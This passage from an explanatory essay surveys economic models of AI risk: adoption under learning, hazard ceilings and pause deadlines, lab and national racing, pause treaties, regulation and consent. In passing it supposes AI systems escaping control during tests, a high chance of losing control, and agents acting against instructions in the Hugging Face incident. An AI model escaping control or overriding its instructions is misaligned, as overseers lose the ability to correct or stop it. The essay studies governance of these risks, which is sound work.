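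Their model assumes that society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that society discovers harms only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and that there is a 35 percent probability that the technology is harmful, in which case full use also causes damage of 30 in each period. Benefits and damage in the second period again count 0.9 times as much.

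Full use in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. Someone who could learn nothing from it should refuse. But if full use reveals any harm and she can then withdraw the technology, the two periods together are worth

−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.35

She should therefore adopt it everywhere at once, as she should whenever the probability of harm is below about 49 percent. (The proposition in Gans's draft has a minus sign in the formula for this cut-off, where his payoffs require a plus.) If she waited, she would learn nothing by the second period.

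If she can't withdraw the technology, learning through wide use risks more harm. With the same numbers, her best choice is to adopt the technology in about 46 percent of its possible uses during the first period and expand if no harm appears. This is worth about 0.9, compared with about −1 for full adoption and 0 for never adopting. Gans therefore finds a reason for some early adoption even when it is irreversible.

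His argument suits harms such as misinformation and job losses, which people can survive and may discover only through experience, but it doesn't suit extinction well, because there would be no second period in which to apply the lesson. Learning from use would help prevent extinction only if smaller failures revealed the danger first, as the Hugging Face incident revealed some of what AI agents do against instructions. Developers can also learn a good deal by testing a system before they release it. The case for waiting is therefore stronger the more they can learn from laboratory tests rather than wide use, and the harder the harm is to undo.

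A regulator may not know how it will learn about a technology's dangers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) proved that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways of learning. An adaptive limit changes as evidence arrives, so the regulator does not have to fix the whole timetable in advance.

### A ceiling and a deadline

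Häggström had criticised Amodei for insisting in an earlier essay that pushing forward was the only option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much protection such a delay could provide.

He starts from two promises a government might make. The first is to cap the hazard rate, which is the risk of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap of 1 percent a month for each company. The second is to set a deadline so that no stage of development arrives more than a year late, which is about how long the group estimates a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

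In Gan's model, the danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in operation, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system, and it depends on how far capability rises. Safety research divides both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) / protection

If developers slow down, they take the same steps over more months, so the total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard rises. Slowing down helps only if safety researchers use the extra time well. One rule Gan considers would limit the computing power for capability research and delay completion by a year. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

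The numbers in his scenario are not measurements:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18 months from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts | Assumption, from the AI Futures Project |
| 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during that time at full speed | Assumption, from the AI Futures Project |
| A month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard | Fitted so that a year's pause lowers the 75 percent to 40 percent, another of the group's judgments |
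| Ceiling of about 5 percent a month for three companies together | Chosen by Gan so that one way of enforcing it delays development by exactly a year |
| 8 percent chance of losing control with a year of safety research first | Output, if research is 69 percent as productive as the fitted figure |

Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

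Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted figure. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then does the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69 percent of the fitted productivity, this leaves the 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. At the fitted productivity, the chance is 2 percent.

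A monthly ceiling on the hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The total is much lower under Gan's policy because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A cap on the total risk would protect people more directly.

Gan's main scenario also supports an earlier pause than Bostrom favours. At the start, a month's pause with ordinary safety research adds about 0.002 to the total hazard and removes about 0.12 from what lies ahead. The added hazard grows as the systems become more dangerous, and the reduction shrinks as less danger remains to prevent. After about 16 months, pausing does more harm than good. Even if later research were three times as productive, a year's pause should begin immediately. Waiting about nine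 months would be better only if half of the early knowledge also became useless for later systems. Gan and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about whether research on today's models will still help with much stronger ones.

The 75 percent figure is far above most survey estimates. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, every hazard would be about 13 times smaller. Researchers would need at least 6 months of work instead of 17 to stay within the same ceiling, so it might be possible to keep both promises even if research productivity were only about a fifth of the fitted figure. The case for a delay would also be weaker, since there would be less risk to remove.

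At today's death rate, about 1.6 percent of people now alive would die during a two-year delay. Even if AI would have saved them all, a delay that cut a 10 percent risk to below about 8.6 percent would be worthwhile for people who care only about life expectancy and whose lives AI would lengthen as much as Bostrom supposes. Gan's fitted figure implies a much larger cut, but nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan takes that as grounds for optimism, but not as a number on which a regulator could base a promise.

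## When several parties decide and others bear the risk

If a laboratory delays its launch to study a system, a rival may launch first. Some people conclude that holding back is pointless, and that if someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it should be someone careful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful".

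### Launching before a worse rival

Suppose a careful laboratory could launch first, with a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't, a rival will certainly launch, with a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that only the first launch matters. Counting everyone, the gain from a launch is 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The careful laboratory launches first | 1.5% | 0.985 × 10 − 0.015 × 1,000 = −5.15 |
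| The rival launches first | 2% | 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 |
| Neither launches | 0 | 0 |

With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll if the laboratory launches first is 40 million lower than if its rival did, but 120 million higher than if neither launched. The laboratory's claim that it reduced the risk and its critics' claim that it is gambling with people's lives are therefore both true.

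The argument can fail if the rival might hold back. If the rival would launch with probability q, refraining carries a risk of 2q percent, so launching first lowers the risk only when q is above 75 percent. If we also count the gain, launching is the better bet when q is above about 50 percent. The rival may also react to competition by cutting its tests. If that raises its risk to 3 percent and each side has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 2.25 percent, which is higher than the risk of leaving the rival alone.

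If the laboratory must give up its chance of launching first to negotiate, talks lower the risk when they have more than a 25 percent chance of preventing both launches. If it can still launch first if the talks fail, any chance of success makes them worthwhile. So even someone who accepts the argument for launching has no reason to dismiss a treaty without trying for one.

### Why racers cut safety

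In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety a team would give up to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

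If no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller. For μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

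More rivals and more enmity raise the risk, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, which is just low enough to make the runner-up give up. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Teams that know none of the capabilities cannot tell whether cutting safety would decide the race, so they cut it less.

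*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm outside the market would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

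For example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that wins and nothing to the loser, and brings a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to each firm. Winning is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2, but letting the rival win is worth −12. Both firms therefore race, even though both would prefer that nobody built AGI. This may help explain a puzzle Tan raises in *The Suicide Region*. The United States and China are speeding up, although the standard theory of option value implies that great uncertainty should make investors wait.

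The number of firms also affects which policies help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer when there are few firms. Restricting computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI less safe. They also suggest that a cautious public project could encourage private competitors to slow down.

### How much a common rule could achieve

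*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates the effect of rivalry among three laboratories. It assumes the same scenario as Gan's work on pauses, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough hazard.

| Reason to refuse the delay | Hazard a month must remove |
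|---|---|
| Impatience for the gains | 0.0025 |
| Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.005 more |
| A month's head start improves the odds of a commercial prize | 0.075 more |
| Total for a racing laboratory | about 0.083 |

When hazards are small, a hazard of 0.01 is about one percentage point of risk. Three laboratories acting as one would accept any month of delay that reduced the hazard by more than 0.0025, so racing laboratories refuse many delays that would benefit all of them. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

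If one laboratory slowed to that pace alone, its rivals would slow somewhat and the chance would fall to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance would fall only to 54 percent, partly because they would race faster. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety audits but set no limit on speed. In his model, laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

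These results cannot show that the commercial prize drives the real race, because Gan set the prize's strength so that his laboratories would race at the assumed speed. In his model, no prize strength produces that race if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, and most survey medians for AI are below that level. The advantage of a common rule over one laboratory's restraint is more believable than the exact percentages, because it depends only on rivals not fully matching that restraint.

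### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what would make such a pause possible.

In one model, two firms advance a technology, and each can stop for good while keeping the profits from what it has built. A disaster would end all profits for both. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 5 percent and carry a 10 percent chance of disaster. Each firm then wants to stop if its rival does. If each can immediately see what the other does, both stop, because the first to stop knows the other will notice and follow. They still develop the technology further than would be best for the two of them together, since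 each ignores the profits it takes from the other.

If firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. In one of the paper's examples, this happens only if detection takes, on average, more than 15 times as long as disaster would take to arrive. When the technology is this dangerous, firms that trust each other to act sensibly can therefore avoid such a race even with quite poor monitoring.

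Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm fears that the other is not sensible and will never stop. In the same example, with detection taking two periods on average, the firms always race to ruin if each gives the other less than about a 9 percent chance of being sensible. Between 9 and 17 percent, they might either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, two sensible firms become much less likely to race forever as trust grows. Faster detection can also do harm when trust is low, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

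In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowledge about rivals made the race more dangerous because a leader could learn that someone was close behind. Learning that a rival has stopped makes the race less dangerous. An agreement on AI would therefore work better if inspectors could confirm that training has stopped without revealing how capable each side's systems are, though this may not be possible.

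Countries face a similar problem with a pause treaty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that each of two countries values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country caught cheating in time returns to the open race and gets 1. Inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. At that rate, cheating is worth an average of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, which is no better than complying.

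The time available for catching a cheat shrinks as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, because its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less to copy. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

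The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, so these limits would matter if the numbers were right. Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the national values he assumes. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in his scenario the leader restarts and still finishes first. His most useful finding is probably that a treaty needs increasingly strict inspection if computing power keeps growing. A treaty that also froze computing power might avoid this problem.

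### A promise to pause alone

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

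This is the "someone else will build it" argument turned into company policy. Only a company far ahead can pause without letting a less careful rival overtake it. But in Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a credible commitment to move slowly can lead competitors to slow down. A promise that lapses when the race is close is much less likely to do that, because that is when rivals most need reassurance.

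In Anthropic's defence, rivals may never have believed that it would keep the old promise if that meant falling behind. A promise to pause if named competitors verifiably did the same would have been easier to keep. It would also fit Fudenberg and Koh's result, and Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down.

Every company can also think of itself as the careful one. If two companies each put their own risk at 1.5 percent and the other's at 2 percent, both will try to launch first, and at least one of them is wrong about which is safer.

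### The most optimistic judge

A technology can be launched too early even if nobody is greedy or afraid of losing. Suppose its true chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, twice the break-even level in the running example, so nobody should launch it. Five laboratories estimate the chance independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting it below 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them launches is

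1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent.

If 20 laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous technology safe enough to release, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 88 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act for everyone, the most optimistic person in effect decides, and that person is likely to be mistaken.

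If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9 percent. Giving each laboratory a veto would be safer still, but it could also block a technology worth launching. If each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting such a technology, at least one would block it 41 percent of the time.

If only one laboratory wants to launch a technology, it should treat the others' refusals as evidence against launching. Suppose the technology was as likely to be good as bad before anyone studied it, and each laboratory independently judges correctly 90 percent of the time. If one is in favour and four are against, the odds are 729 to 1 that the technology is bad. Real laboratories use similar methods and read the same research, so four refusals should count for less than this, but they should still make the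 fifth laboratory hesitate.

### Private gains and public losses

A developer collects money from its customers, while other people bear some of the harm. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for the harm it causes to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this tax fails when developers and society disagree about the risk.

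Suppose a new system would earn its developer 10, but might cause 200 in harm to people who never bought it. Society puts the chance of this at 10 percent, so the expected harm is 20, more than the system would earn, and nobody should release it. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent. If the government will impose a tax equal to any harm that occurs, the developer expects to pay 4 and releases the system anyway. A tax five times as high would stop this developer, but another developer who shared society's estimate would expect to pay 100, and might abandon a much more valuable product. The government cannot set the right tax because it does not know what each developer believes.

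Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow a full release or require a test on a limited number of users, then use the test results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer thinks to follow this procedure. If a test on 1 percent of users were certain to reveal any harm, the test itself would have an expected value of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and a later release if the system proved safe would add 0.9 × 10 = 9. Testing would then be much better than releasing the system at once or banning it.

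Financial regulators in many countries already run trials of this kind, and Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about the system's risks. But the proposal's model has only one developer, so testing can't put a developer behind its rivals. The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. This is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but an AI system that escaped control during a small test could still harm everyone. A tax would not work for extinction, even if everyone agreed about the risk, since nobody would survive to collect it.

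### Risks that other people did not accept

Critics often compare building advanced AI to playing Russian roulette. A 10 percent chance of extinction is like one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver. Someone who plays alone risks only his own life. But he wrongs a stranger if he points the gun at her and promises her a fortune for surviving, even if the prize is large enough to make the gamble good for her.

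Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He asks for a majority's consent instead, but there is little sign that a majority would give it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose figures came from an AI agent's search, reports that 63 percent of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. We can't infer from those answers how people would vote on a particular launch, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

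Paying people for the risk would be extremely expensive. Even at $1 million per life, a developer who imposed a 1 percent risk would owe the world $80 trillion in benefits, spread over everyone, including people who own no shares and never use its products.

In practice, the gains would probably be very uneven. If a 1 percent risk of death is as bad for an American as losing about $100,000, as in Jones's calculation, an investor who gains $1 million from a launch is much better off, while a worker who gains $20,000 is worse off, and one who loses her job is worse off still. Bostrom argues that the old and sick should prefer an earlier launch, but children have the most years to lose and have no vote. An average gain can therefore hide large losses for people who had no part in the decision.

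Regulators usually set stricter limits on risks that people have not chosen. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tolerates a higher risk for workers, who are paid for their jobs, than for people who live near a hazardous plant.

| Risk | Approximate limit or target |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker, Britain | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public, Britain | 1 in 10,000 per year |
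| Severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core, United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Any one type of failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

A 1 percent chance of extinction spread over ten years gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. That equals the British limit for workers and is ten times the limit for the public. Even the public limit is too lax for extinction risk, because it would allow 800,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people and was meant for accidents that leave the rest of the country able to help.

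Strict limits can also kill people who never agreed to them. If a country closes its nuclear plants and burns more coal, the air pollution kills people. If advanced AI is banned, patients might likewise die of diseases that it would have helped to cure. If people could veto any policy that might kill them, they could veto a ban on advanced AI as well as its launch, and no policy would be allowed.

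This is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimous consent, but it does not give a company permission to launch. A company that decides not to build a system endangers no one, just as a chemist endangers no one by not inventing a drug. A government that bans the system must answer to the patients, because it stops others from helping them. However, a patient who tries a dangerous drug usually risks only her own life. If the drug might also kill her neighbours, her consent is not enough, and they should have a say too.
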